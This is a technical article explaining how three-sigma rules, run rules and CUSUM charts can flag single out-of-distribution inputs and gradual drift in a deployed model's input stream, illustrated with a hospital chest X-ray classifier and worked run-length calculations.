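# Three-sigma rules and CUSUM charts for detecting single anomalies and gradual drift in machine-learning inputs

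## Single anomalies, drift and the score that is monitored

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed set of examples, its training data, and is then used on new inputs. The sequence of inputs it receives over time after deployment is its input stream. Two things can go wrong with this stream: a single input may be of a kind absent from the training data, or the inputs as a whole may come to differ from the training data, sometimes so slowly that no single input looks odd.

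Factories have long had the same two problems with their products, and their engineers use control charts to detect both. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that mark the range expected while nothing has changed. Walter Shewhart introduced the method in 1931, according to *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024). His three-sigma rule signals when a single plotted value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean under normal conditions. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, tracks a running sum of deviations, so that many small ones in the same direction eventually produce a signal. Both charts plot numbers, so using them to monitor X-ray images requires first computing a number from each image.

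### Why a model fails on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no other outputs, and it may do so with high confidence. Training strengthens whatever features separate the two animals, so an airplane that shares some of those features with one of them can be confidently classified as that animal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that the fault lies in the task itself, since learning to separate cats from dogs does not require a model to represent what distinguishes airplanes from both. An input of a kind that was absent from the training data is usually called an out-of-distribution input. Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that networks often misclassify such inputs with high confidence. The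 model's own confidence is therefore a poor way to detect them.

*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a test in which a model for chest X-rays was given a foot X-ray. The model could choose from fourteen abnormality labels and "No finding", and it returned "No finding". The highest probability on any label was 0.541, lower than for nearly all ordinary chest images, so in this case the confidence did hint that the input was unusual. But a clinician who saw only the label would have taken the image for a healthy chest.

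### From an image to one score

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, often about a thousand, which we write as a vector $\mathbf{x}$. The average of the feature vectors of all the training images is $\mathbf{m}$. A score is one number per input that measures how far the input lies from the training data. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) computed it in two ways, both measured from $\mathbf{m}$, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*.

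Cosine similarity compares directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{m})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{m}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of each image feature and the matching feature of the training mean, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An unfamiliar image therefore has a low cosine similarity, and problems appear on the chart as a drop.

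Mahalanobis distance works the other way round and rises as an image becomes less familiar:

$$D(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m})^{\top}S^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m})}$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training features, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance uses the inverse of $S$, so a deviation counts for more when it runs against the pattern of the training data. For example, two features might have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because only the first point fits the pattern.

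One variant of the score, studied by Müller and Hein, is the squared distance to the nearest class mean. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. They found that the features of several strong image models violate this assumption badly, which makes detection worse. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the score accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images when used with one classifier, but only 31.3% with a slightly less accurate classifier.

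A score can also fail because the features lack the information needed to detect a change. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes hardly better than chance. No control chart can fix this, because the three-sigma rule and the CUSUM chart both use only the score and can't detect a change that doesn't affect it.

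### The baseline, and how long a chart runs before it signals

Scores vary even under normal conditions. Their mean is their sum divided by their count. Their standard deviation measures their typical spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The baseline is the mean and standard deviation of the plotted quantity under normal conditions, and sigma is that standard deviation.

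A chart can plot single scores or batch means, where a batch mean is the average score of all inputs in one period, such as a day. Averages vary less than the values that go into them, so three sigma is a shorter distance on a chart of daily means than on a chart of single scores. A distance given in sigmas is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether sigma is the standard deviation of single scores or of batch means.

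Subtracting the baseline mean from a value and dividing by sigma gives a standardised value. If single scores have a baseline mean of 20 and a sigma of 4, a score of 30 has a standardised value of 2.5. Many quantities follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape in which about 68% of values lie within one sigma of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. Scores may not follow this curve, because a distance cannot fall below zero and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Either may therefore have one long tail, in which case these percentages do not hold.

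The standard measure of a chart's performance is its average run length (ARL), the expected number of plotted values until a signal. The ARL should be long when nothing has changed, since every signal is then false, and short after a real change. If each plotted value has an independent 1-in-100 chance of a false signal, the ARL is 100. That means about one false alarm every three months for a chart of daily means, but one a day for a chart of single scores at a hospital that takes 100 images a day. Researchers usually design charts for an ARL of 200 or 370 under normal conditions. Zwetsloot and colleagues object to this practice and want the ARL to be based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in each application.

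### Ordinary variation and special causes

Shewhart wanted to separate two kinds of variation. Common causes are the many small influences always present in a process, and they produce the expected variation. A special cause (Shewhart's word was "assignable") is something new that one could in principle find and remove. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, apply the distinction to hospital software, using the example of an algorithm that predicts a patient's blood pressure. Blood pressure fluctuates by itself, so the algorithm will always make some errors, which are acceptable as long as they match the manufacturer's specification. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the link between a patient's medication history and later readings changes, and the resulting extra error has a special cause.

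Chart limits are meant to distinguish ordinary variation from variation with a special cause, and analysts set them from data. Control-chart practice has two phases. In Phase I, analysts review a fixed set of past values, remove those they can trace to a special cause, and estimate the baseline from the rest. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise care here, because discarding values that are merely unusual biases the estimate. In Phase II, the limits stay fixed while new values arrive one at a time. Average run length applies only to Phase II, because it measures the time until the next signal, which is undefined for a fixed set of past data.

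Feng and colleagues also divide special causes into isolated ones, which affect a single observation, and sustained ones. In a monitored input stream, these correspond to individual anomalies and drift. An individual anomaly is an input whose score lies far from the baseline while the rest of the stream is normal. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of the inputs, either sudden (a step) or gradual (a ramp). The response to an anomaly is a *flag*, which marks the input so that a person can check it before anyone relies on the model's output. The response to drift is an *alarm*, which signals that the stream has changed.

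### Three cases at one hospital

Suppose a hospital runs a model that reads chest X-rays, and one day somebody sends it an X-ray of a knee. This can easily happen, because the descriptive data attached to X-ray files are inconsistent. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes a program built for this reason to recognise the body part in an image. The knee image should score far from the baseline, while the images before and after it are ordinary chests. It is a single anomaly, so the monitor should flag that image without raising an alarm about the whole stream.

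Next, the hospital replaces its scanner. The new images are slightly sharper or differ a little in contrast, and every score rises by a small amount, say half the standard deviation of individual scores. No single image looks unusual, since the typical image now scores where one at the 69th percentile used to. But all the scores have shifted in the same direction, and the shift will last.

This is drift in the form of a step. It would be a ramp if the hospital phased out the old scanner over several months, one of the scenarios that Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues simulate in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023). The CUSUM chart suits this pattern. It subtracts a small allowance, $k$, from each deviation before adding it to the sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the sum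 passes a decision threshold, $h$. The allowance mostly cancels out ordinary fluctuations, whereas a lasting shift larger than the allowance keeps adding to the sum.

The third case involves both anomalies and drift. About 0.5% of the images that reach the model have always been unsuitable, and that share rises to 4%. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a change of this size with a stream of 100 CT images a day, in which the daily share of wrongly oriented images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%. Each unsuitable image is an anomaly and should be flagged, like the knee image. Their growing number is drift, perhaps because a new clinic has joined the network and labels its files differently, and should trigger an alarm.

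In this third case, single images and the average score each provide information that the other does not. If unsuitable images arrive independently, a hospital with 100 images a day sees at least one on about 39% of days before the rise and on 98% of days after it. One flagged image is therefore no evidence of a change, and a rule that checks images one at a time cannot detect that flags have become more frequent. The average score does reflect the increase, but only slightly. If an unsuitable image lies 10 sigma from the baseline mean, an increase of 3.5 percentage points moves the average of the whole stream by 0.035 × 10, or 0.35 sigma of a single score. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software package for testing data, similarly warns that a batch can pass a drift test while containing a few real anomalies, because they are too diluted to affect the result.

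The baseline is also a problem here because it already includes the 0.5% of images that are unsuitable. A low, steady rate of such images therefore counts as normal to anyone monitoring the stream, even though each one is still a special cause for whoever is responsible for that patient.

### What a signal leaves open

A flag or an alarm indicates a difference from the baseline but does not identify its cause. When Zamzmi and colleagues mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones, their CUSUM chart raised an alarm, but they caution against reading it as proof that patients' ages had changed, since a new site or imaging technique could have had the same effect. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the software that prepares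 the data. A software fault needs to be repaired, and retraining the model on the faulty data would be the wrong response.

A signal also does not establish that the model has become less accurate. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their drift detector picked up the first wave, but the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, hardly changed.

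Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that have no effect on the final layer, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six tests. The alarms were correct, because the features had changed, but the classifiers performed as well as before. Monitors that use cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance can raise the same kind of alarm, because these measures are also computed from features.

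Conversely, a chart with no alarms or a steady AUROC does not prove that a model still works properly. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a breast-cancer model kept its ability to rank cases on images from unfamiliar scanners, but its outputs shifted. The fixed cut-off between "suspicious" and "clear" then fell in the wrong place, which upset the balance between missed cancers and false positives. Charts of input scores also cannot show a change in the correct answers if the images stay the same, which can happen when doctors revise the definition of a disease.

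Checking whether a model's accuracy has fallen requires labelled cases, which are slow and expensive to obtain. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift detection to decide when to obtain them. After an alarm, experts label a sample of recent images, and the model's results on that sample show whether its accuracy has fallen.

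## The three-sigma rule judges each value by itself

With $\mu$ for the baseline mean and $\sigma$ for the baseline standard deviation, the three-sigma rule signals when the standardised value $z$ of a plotted value $x$ lies above 3 or below −3:

$$|z|>3,\qquad z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

For scores with a baseline mean of 20 and a sigma of 4, the limits are 8 and 32, so the rule passes a score of 30 and flags a score of 33.

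### Why three sigma

Shewhart (1931) presented the three-sigma rule in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* as part of a procedure called Criterion I, which grew out of several years' work at Bell Telephone Laboratories. An engineer divides the measurements into small groups, each taken under conditions that seem the same, and calculates a statistic such as the average for each group. The limits lie three standard deviations of that statistic above and below its expected value, and any point outside them counts as a sign of trouble. A chart of single scores is the special case in which each group has one member.

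Shewhart chose three partly for economic reasons. Engineers look for trouble that does not exist when the limits are too narrow and miss real trouble when they are too wide, and both mistakes cost money. He thought the limits should ideally cut off equal shares of the distribution at its two ends. But engineers seldom knew the distribution well enough to place such limits, so he settled for limits $t$ standard deviations from the mean on each side.

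Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least $1-1/t^2$ of any distribution lies within $t$ standard deviations of its mean. For $t=3$, at most one ninth, or about 11%, of values from a stable process fall outside the limits. The inequality holds for other values of $t$ too, and Shewhart chose three because experience suggested that it was "an acceptable economic value".

Shewhart defended the choice on the same grounds in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939). Engineers who looked for the cause of a point outside the limits almost always found one. He saw little use in more exact probability limits, because the assumptions behind them don't hold until a process is stable.

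This experience came from factories, so it does not show that three is the right number for a hospital's image stream, where checking a flagged X-ray and missing a bad one have quite different consequences. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual risk of a false signal, about two in a thousand, as purely arbitrary and leaves the choice to whoever has to bear the risk.

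### False signals and lasting shifts

Suppose ordinary values are normally distributed, and write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of the standard normal distribution below $z$. Then $\Phi(-3)=0.00135$, and by symmetry the same share lies above $+3$, so the chance that an ordinary value falls outside the limits is $p=0.0027$.

If the values are independent, the first signal comes at value number $n$ when the previous $n-1$ values pass and the $n$th does not. The average run length is the average of $n$:

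$$\text{ARL}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-p)^{n-1}p=\frac{1}{p}=\frac{1}{0.0027}\approx 370.$$

Run lengths vary widely around this average. The chance of at least one false signal in the first 100 values is 24%, and the first one comes within 257 values half the time.

Now suppose that the mean rises by $d$ sigma and stays there, while the spread remains the same. The upper limit is then only $3-d$ sigma above the new mean, and the lower limit is $3+d$ below it. The chance that a single value signals becomes

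$$p(d)=\Phi(d-3)+\Phi(-d-3),$$

and the average run length is $1/p(d)$. The second term matters only for small shifts.

| Lasting shift, in sigma of the plotted values | Chance that one value signals | Average run length | Chance of a signal within 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0027 | 370 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.0064 | 155 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.0228 | 44 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 0.0668 | 15 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.159 | 6.3 | 82% |
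| 3 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.977 | 1.02 | over 99.9% |

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the same run lengths for the shifts it covers. A blog post from the statistical software maker JMP, *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, lists a run length of 15.97 for a shift of 1.5 sigma, but the formula gives 14.97.

The last row also describes an individual anomaly. If knee X-rays score 5 sigma above the baseline mean on average, with the usual standard deviation of one sigma, the rule flags a single knee image among chest images with probability 0.977. The rule has only one chance to flag an individual anomaly, whereas it can catch a lasting shift at any later value. If knee images scored only 3 sigma above the mean on average, the rule would miss half of them. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for isolated outliers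 and large shifts, and the figures in the table support that recommendation.

Small shifts are harder to detect with this rule. The replaced scanner in the earlier example raised every score by half a sigma, which gives an average run length of 155. At 100 images a day, the first flag after the change therefore comes after about a day and a half on average, but it looks exactly like the false flags the hospital was already getting. Flags rise from about two a week before the change to four or five afterwards, and someone would have to count them for several weeks to be confident that they had become more frequent.

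### False flags at volume

Every ordinary input has the same chance of being falsely flagged, so the number of false flags grows in proportion to the number of inputs. At 100 inputs a day, a chance of 0.0027 gives 0.27 false flags a day, or roughly 100 a year. At a million inputs a day, it gives 2,700 a day. A factory that plots one average an hour can investigate every signal, but the operator of a large online service would have too many to check.

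The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common real anomalies are. In the hospital where 0.5% of images are unsuitable, there is one such image every two days. If unsuitable images score 10 sigma from the mean, the rule catches practically all of them, and about 65% of all flags are correct. If a service with a million inputs a day instead receives one unsuitable input in every 10,000, it gets 100 correct flags and 2,700 false ones a day. Only one flag in 28 is then correct, although the rule detects unsuitable inputs just as well.

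Dropping one of the two limits reduces the false flags. An unfamiliar image raises the Mahalanobis distance, so the lower limit mostly flags unusually typical images. Dropping it halves the false flags, to 1,350 per million. With cosine similarity, the unneeded limit is the upper one.

An operator can also reduce false flags by moving the limits further out, but the rule then misses more anomalies. Two limits must sit at 4.42 sigma to give only 10 false flags per million inputs. This lowers the chance of catching an anomaly from 0.977 to 0.72 for inputs that average 5 sigma from the baseline, but hardly changes it for inputs that average 10 sigma. Whether wider limits miss too many anomalies therefore depends mainly on how far the anomalies that matter lie from the baseline.

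### Skewed scores

These figures assume a normal distribution, which scores often do not follow. The exponential distribution, for example, is strongly skewed and is a standard model for waiting times between random events. Most of its values lie close to zero, with a long tail to the right, and its standard deviation equals its mean.

If both are 1, the upper three-sigma limit is $1+3=4$, and the share of ordinary values above it is

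$$e^{-4}=0.0183,$$

or one in 55. The lower limit is −2, which no value can reach. The average run length under normal conditions is thus 55 instead of 370. A hospital with 100 images a day would get almost two false flags a day, and a service with a million inputs would get about 18,300.

Milder skew has a smaller effect. In a NIST example, a count of rare events follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8. The three-sigma upper limit is 3.48, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.009, more than six times the 0.00135 for a normal distribution.

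Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. In *Why Three-Sigma Limits?*, Wheeler argues that in practice 99% to 100% of values from a stable process lie within three standard deviations of the mean, however skewed the distribution. For an exponential distribution, the share is slightly lower, at 98.2%. The difference is hardly noticeable on a chart with a few dozen points, but it adds thousands of flags a day in a stream of a million daily inputs.

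Zwetsloot and colleagues object on other grounds. They argue that keeping a high share of ordinary values inside the limits does not establish that the chart can detect a change, and that with skewed data it may signal less often after some changes than before them. In the exponential example, if the mean falls from 1 to 0.8, the chance of a value above 4 drops from 0.0183 to $e^{-5}=0.0067$, and the average run length rises from 55 to 148.

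This second objection matters less for the scores used here. If a distance score has a long right tail, unfamiliar inputs fall on the same side, and a drop in the average distance is rarely a concern. The extra false flags are the more serious problem.

### Setting limits from percentiles

The usual remedy is to set the limits directly from observed scores, using percentiles. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the data lies. If only high scores matter and a false-flag rate of 0.27% is acceptable, the limit is the 99.73rd percentile of scores under normal conditions. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, that is 5.9, or 4.9 sigma above the mean. If low scores matter too and false flags should be equally likely on each side, the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles replace −3 and +3 sigma.

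Shewhart would have preferred percentile limits with equal tails, but he lacked the data to set them. A deployed model, however, can quickly produce thousands of scores.

The scores should come from held-out images that were not used to train the model or to calculate the training mean and covariance. Training images tend to lie closer to their own mean than new images do, so limits based on them would be too tight. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise a similar split for charts that plot a model's residuals, with one part of the past data used to fit the model and a separate calibration part used to set the limits.

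Estimating the 99.73rd percentile takes a lot of data. Of 1,000 held-out scores, only two or three lie above it, so the limit depends on a few images. With 10,000 scores, about 27 lie above it, and the actual rate of false flags will typically be within 20% of the intended rate. A hospital with 100 images a day needs more than three months to collect 10,000 scores.

Unsuitable images in the held-out set can do more damage. Suppose that 0.5% of the held-out images are unsuitable, as in the hospital example, and that they make up the top 0.5% of scores. A limit at the 99.73rd percentile then falls among them, and in use it would let 46% of unsuitable images pass. A limit calculated from the mean and standard deviation is less vulnerable. If the unsuitable images score 10 sigma above the ordinary mean, they raise this limit only from 3 to 3.7 sigma of the ordinary scores, and it still catches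 practically all of them. Anyone who uses percentile limits should therefore check the highest-scoring held-out images first and remove those that do not belong.

An analyst could instead transform the scores, for example by taking logarithms, until they look normal, and then apply the three-sigma rule. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise great caution with this, citing Khakifirooz, Tercero-Gómez and Woodall, who found that transforming data at the outset can mask informative outliers. A logarithm compresses the long right tail of a distance score, where the anomalies are.

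### Why the rule cannot accumulate evidence

Another weakness of the three-sigma rule, which better limits do not fix, is that it ignores earlier values when judging a new one. Shuffling a year's scores would not change which images it flags.

Suppose twenty scores in a row lie exactly one sigma above the baseline mean. About 16% of ordinary values are at least that high, so no single score is unusual. But the chance of twenty consecutive independent values that high is $0.159^{20}$, or about one in 10 quadrillion. Together the scores are overwhelming evidence of a change, but the three-sigma rule flags none of them because it judges each one separately.

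*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a more realistic example, using simulated measurements with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven values, the mean rises by about 1.3 sigma. The next eight values are all 1.1 to 2.0 sigma above the old mean, but none crosses a limit. With a shift of that size, the rule gives no signal in the first eight values about 70% of the time.

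Shewhart knew that the order of the values mattered. In his 1939 book, he averaged 204 measurements of electrical insulation in groups of four, keeping them in the order the factory had made the pieces. Some averages fell outside the limits, and further research found the causes. He then drew the same 204 numbers at random from a bowl and averaged them in fours again, and the chart showed no sign of trouble. The causes had affected neighbouring pieces, so their effects showed in the averages only when those pieces were grouped together.

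Shewhart also wanted engineers to watch for trends inside the limits. He did not think it feasible to give a definite rule for them.

### Run rules as a partial memory

Definite rules followed soon afterwards. According to Klein, in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, Shewhart himself proposed the first of them in 1941, and a handbook from the manufacturer Western Electric later described several. A run rule signals when several recent values form an unlikely pattern, even though none of them lies beyond three sigma. Three common versions signal when

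- two of three successive values lie more than 2 sigma from the mean, on the same side;
- four of five lie more than 1 sigma from the mean, on the same side;
- eight in a row lie on the same side of the mean.

In the simulated example, the four-of-five rule signals at the fourth value after the change. The eight-in-a-row rule signals at the seventh, because the last value before the change also happened to be above the mean.

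Run lengths are harder to calculate with these rules because the chance of a signal depends on earlier values. Champ and Woodall (1987) solved this problem with Markov chains in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*. Each state of the chain stands for a pattern of recent values, and each new value moves the chart to another state with a known probability. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the expected number of values until a signal.

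*Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, Knoth's documentation for a statistics program, reproduces their results. The table below gives average run lengths for the three-sigma rule alone and with one run rule added. The run lengths should be long in the first row and short in the others.

| Lasting shift, in sigma of the plotted values | Three-sigma rule alone | With two of three beyond 2 sigma | With four of five beyond 1 sigma | With eight in a row on one side |
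|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 225 | 166 | 153 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 104 | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 20.0 | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

For a shift of one sigma, the eight-in-a-row rule cuts the average detection delay from 44 values to 15, and the four-of-five rule cuts it to 13. Each rule also more than doubles the frequency of false signals. With all three run rules added, a false signal occurs every 92 values on average, according to Klein.

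Some of the gain in speed comes from signalling more often. If we narrow the limits of the plain rule to 2.72 sigma, its run length under normal conditions is 153, the same as for the version with the eight-in-a-row rule. It then takes an average of 23 values to detect a one-sigma shift, compared with 15 for the version with the run rule. So about 21 of the 29 values saved come from accepting more false signals, and the other 8 come from using the sequence of values.

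Klein made the comparison fairer by designing run rules that replace the three-sigma rule and have the same run length of 370 under normal conditions. The simpler one signals when two successive values lie beyond the same limit. If $p$ is the chance that an ordinary value lies beyond one particular limit, the average run length is

$$\text{ARL}=\frac{1+p}{2p^2}.$$

Setting this to 370 gives $p=0.037$ and limits at 1.78 sigma. The average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift is then 26 values, compared with 44 for the three-sigma rule. Klein's other rule, which requires two of three values to fall beyond 1.93 sigma, takes 23.

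These replacement rules never signal on one value alone, so in a stream of chest X-rays they would miss a single knee X-ray, however extreme its score. Run rules can supplement the three-sigma rule in such a stream, but not replace it.

Run rules also depend more on their assumptions. With exponential scores, 63% of ordinary values lie below the mean, and the chance that eight given values all lie below it is 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for a symmetrical distribution. Counting from the median instead of the mean solves this. Dependence between neighbouring values is harder to deal with. If several images of the same patient arrive in a row, their scores will tend to be similar, and runs will occur without any drift. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that such correlation can produce many misleading signals unless analysts adapt the chart.

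Even when the assumptions hold, the eight-in-a-row rule uses only the last eight values, and only which side of the mean each is on. It treats a value 0.1 sigma above the mean the same as one 1.9 sigma above it, and a single value just below the mean restarts the count. After the scanner change, which raised scores by half a sigma, 69% of scores lie above the old mean, but the chance that eight given scores all do is only about 5%.

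The CUSUM chart adds up deviations, taking their size into account, and detects a one-sigma shift after about 10 values on average, with fewer false alarms than the three-sigma rule. Adding run rules to it helps little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared two published combinations of run rules and CUSUM with the plain chart in large simulations, and found no convincing reason to give up the plain chart.

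## The CUSUM chart adds up small deviations

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, described the cumulative-sum chart in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). He wanted a practical rule that used earlier measurements as well as the latest one. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that Page was not looking for a rule he could prove optimal. Proofs that the chart is optimal followed in 1971 and 1986.

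### From a plain sum to a chart

The simplest way to use earlier values is to add up all the standardised values so far. Before any shift, positive and negative values cancel on average. After a lasting shift of $d$ sigma, the sum rises by an average of $d$ with each new value.

In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains why a plain running sum of deviations does not work. The sum of $n$ independent standardised values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so it tends to move further from zero the longer the chart runs. After 10,000 ordinary values, it is typically about 100 away from zero even though the process has not changed. No fixed limit can separate this random movement from a real change.

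Page solved this problem with the allowance $k$ and the reset to zero. Because a sum of this kind can detect a change in only one direction, the usual chart has an upper sum $C^+$ for increases and a lower sum $C^-$ for decreases:

$$C^+_t=\max\left(0,\;C^+_{t-1}+z_t-k\right),\qquad C^-_t=\max\left(0,\;C^-_{t-1}-z_t-k\right).$$

Here $z_t$ is the $t$-th standardised value, and both sums start at zero. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the decision threshold $h$. Both $k$ and $h$ are in units of sigma.

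The allowance stops the upward wandering, but without the reset it would delay detection. With $k=0.5$, the upper sum would fall by half a sigma per value under normal conditions, reaching about −500 after 1,000 values. If the mean then rose by one sigma, the sum would climb by only 0.5 per value and need about 1,010 values to reach a threshold of 5. With the reset, the sum starts from zero or above and needs about ten.

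The following nine standardised values show the upper sum at work, with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$.

| Value number | Standardised value | Value minus allowance | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

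The sum passes 5 at the ninth value, and the chart raises an alarm. No value reaches 2 sigma, so the three-sigma rule gives no signal. The lower sum stays at zero.

The eight-in-a-row run rule would have signalled one value earlier than the CUSUM chart, since all nine values are above the mean, but adding it to the three-sigma rule produces about three times as many false signals as this CUSUM chart. If the third value had been −0.1 instead of 0.3, the run rule would not have signalled at any of the nine values. The upper sum would have ended at 5.0 instead of 5.4, and a tenth value above 0.5 would have set off the alarm.

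### Why the sum stays low and then climbs

Under normal conditions, a standardised value averages zero, so the upper sum falls by an average of $k$ per step until it reaches zero. With $k=0.5$, only 31% of ordinary values raise it. The sum therefore stays at or near zero most of the time and rises briefly when a few high values occur close together.

After a lasting shift of $d$ sigma, values average $d$, and the sum changes by $d-k$ per step on average. If $d$ is larger than $k$, the sum now tends to rise, and the time it takes to climb from zero to the threshold is roughly

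$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{h}{d-k}.$$

For $k=0.5$, $h=5$ and a shift of one sigma, this gives 10 values. The exact average is 10.4.

The estimate is less accurate for other shifts. For a 3-sigma shift it gives 2 values, but the true average is 2.6, partly because the sum usually overshoots the threshold. For a 0.75-sigma shift it gives 20, but the true average is 17. The sum climbs slowly in this case, so chance fluctuations matter more. On balance they raise the sum, because the reset stops it from falling below zero but doesn't limit its rises.

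For the same reason, the chart can detect even shifts no larger than the allowance. When $d=k$, the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, but chance fluctuations carry it past 5 after 38 values on average. The formula also assumes that the mean shifts in a single step. During a ramp, $d$ keeps growing, so the sum climbs slowly at first and then faster.

### Run lengths beside the three-sigma rule

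JMP lists average run lengths for a CUSUM chart with its software's default settings, $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. The table compares them with those of the three-sigma rule, for independent, normally distributed values and a shift present from the start.

| Lasting shift, in sigma of the plotted values | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM chart, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
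| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM chart detects shifts of half a sigma and one sigma about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart, and 2-sigma shifts about a third faster. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* cites a 1976 result by Lucas with the same factor of four at one sigma. It also notes that the advantage shrinks when the Shewhart chart uses run rules. According to SAS, CUSUM charts are also harder to design, and harder to read because neighbouring points share most of their data.

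The two rules detect a shift of slightly more than 2.5 sigma equally fast, and the three-sigma rule detects larger shifts faster. It needs only one value outside its limits, whereas the sum, starting from zero, needs a value above 5.5 sigma to raise an alarm in a single step. For large lasting shifts, the difference in delay averages less than one value. It matters much more for a single anomaly, because no second unusual value follows to raise the sum further.

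The table puts the CUSUM chart at a slight disadvantage, because the chart gives a false signal every 465 values on average, while the three-sigma rule gives one every 370. Lowering $h$ to 4.77 gives the chart the same false-alarm rate as the three-sigma rule and cuts its delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 values to about 9.9. The shift size at which the two rules are equally fast changes only slightly, to about 2.6 sigma.

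The difference in delay grows when false alarms must be rarer. Widening the three-sigma rule's limits to 3.2 sigma doubles its run length under normal conditions from 370 values to 740, but raises the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 44 values to 73. Raising $h$ to about 5.7 doubles the CUSUM chart's run length from 465 values to 930 and adds only 1.4 values to the delay.

Bourazas points out that Shewhart's rule is a kind of CUSUM chart. With $k=3$ and $h=0$, the upper sum raises an alarm as soon as one value exceeds 3 sigma, the upper limit of the three-sigma rule. An allowance of 3 suits a shift of 6 sigma, because the best allowance is half the shift.

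### Why the allowance is half the shift

The value $k=d/2$ follows from comparing two explanations of the data. On one, the standardised values still come from a normal distribution with mean 0. On the other, they come from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a value $z$ is its probability density under the shifted distribution, $f_1(z)$, divided by its density under the original one, $f_0(z)$. Taking the logarithm gives

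$$\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}=\log\frac{e^{-(z-d)^2/2}}{e^{-z^2/2}}=\frac{z^2-(z-d)^2}{2}=dz-\frac{d^2}{2}=d\left(z-\frac{d}{2}\right).$$

A value is more probable under the shifted mean than under the original mean exactly when it exceeds $d/2$, where the two bell curves cross.

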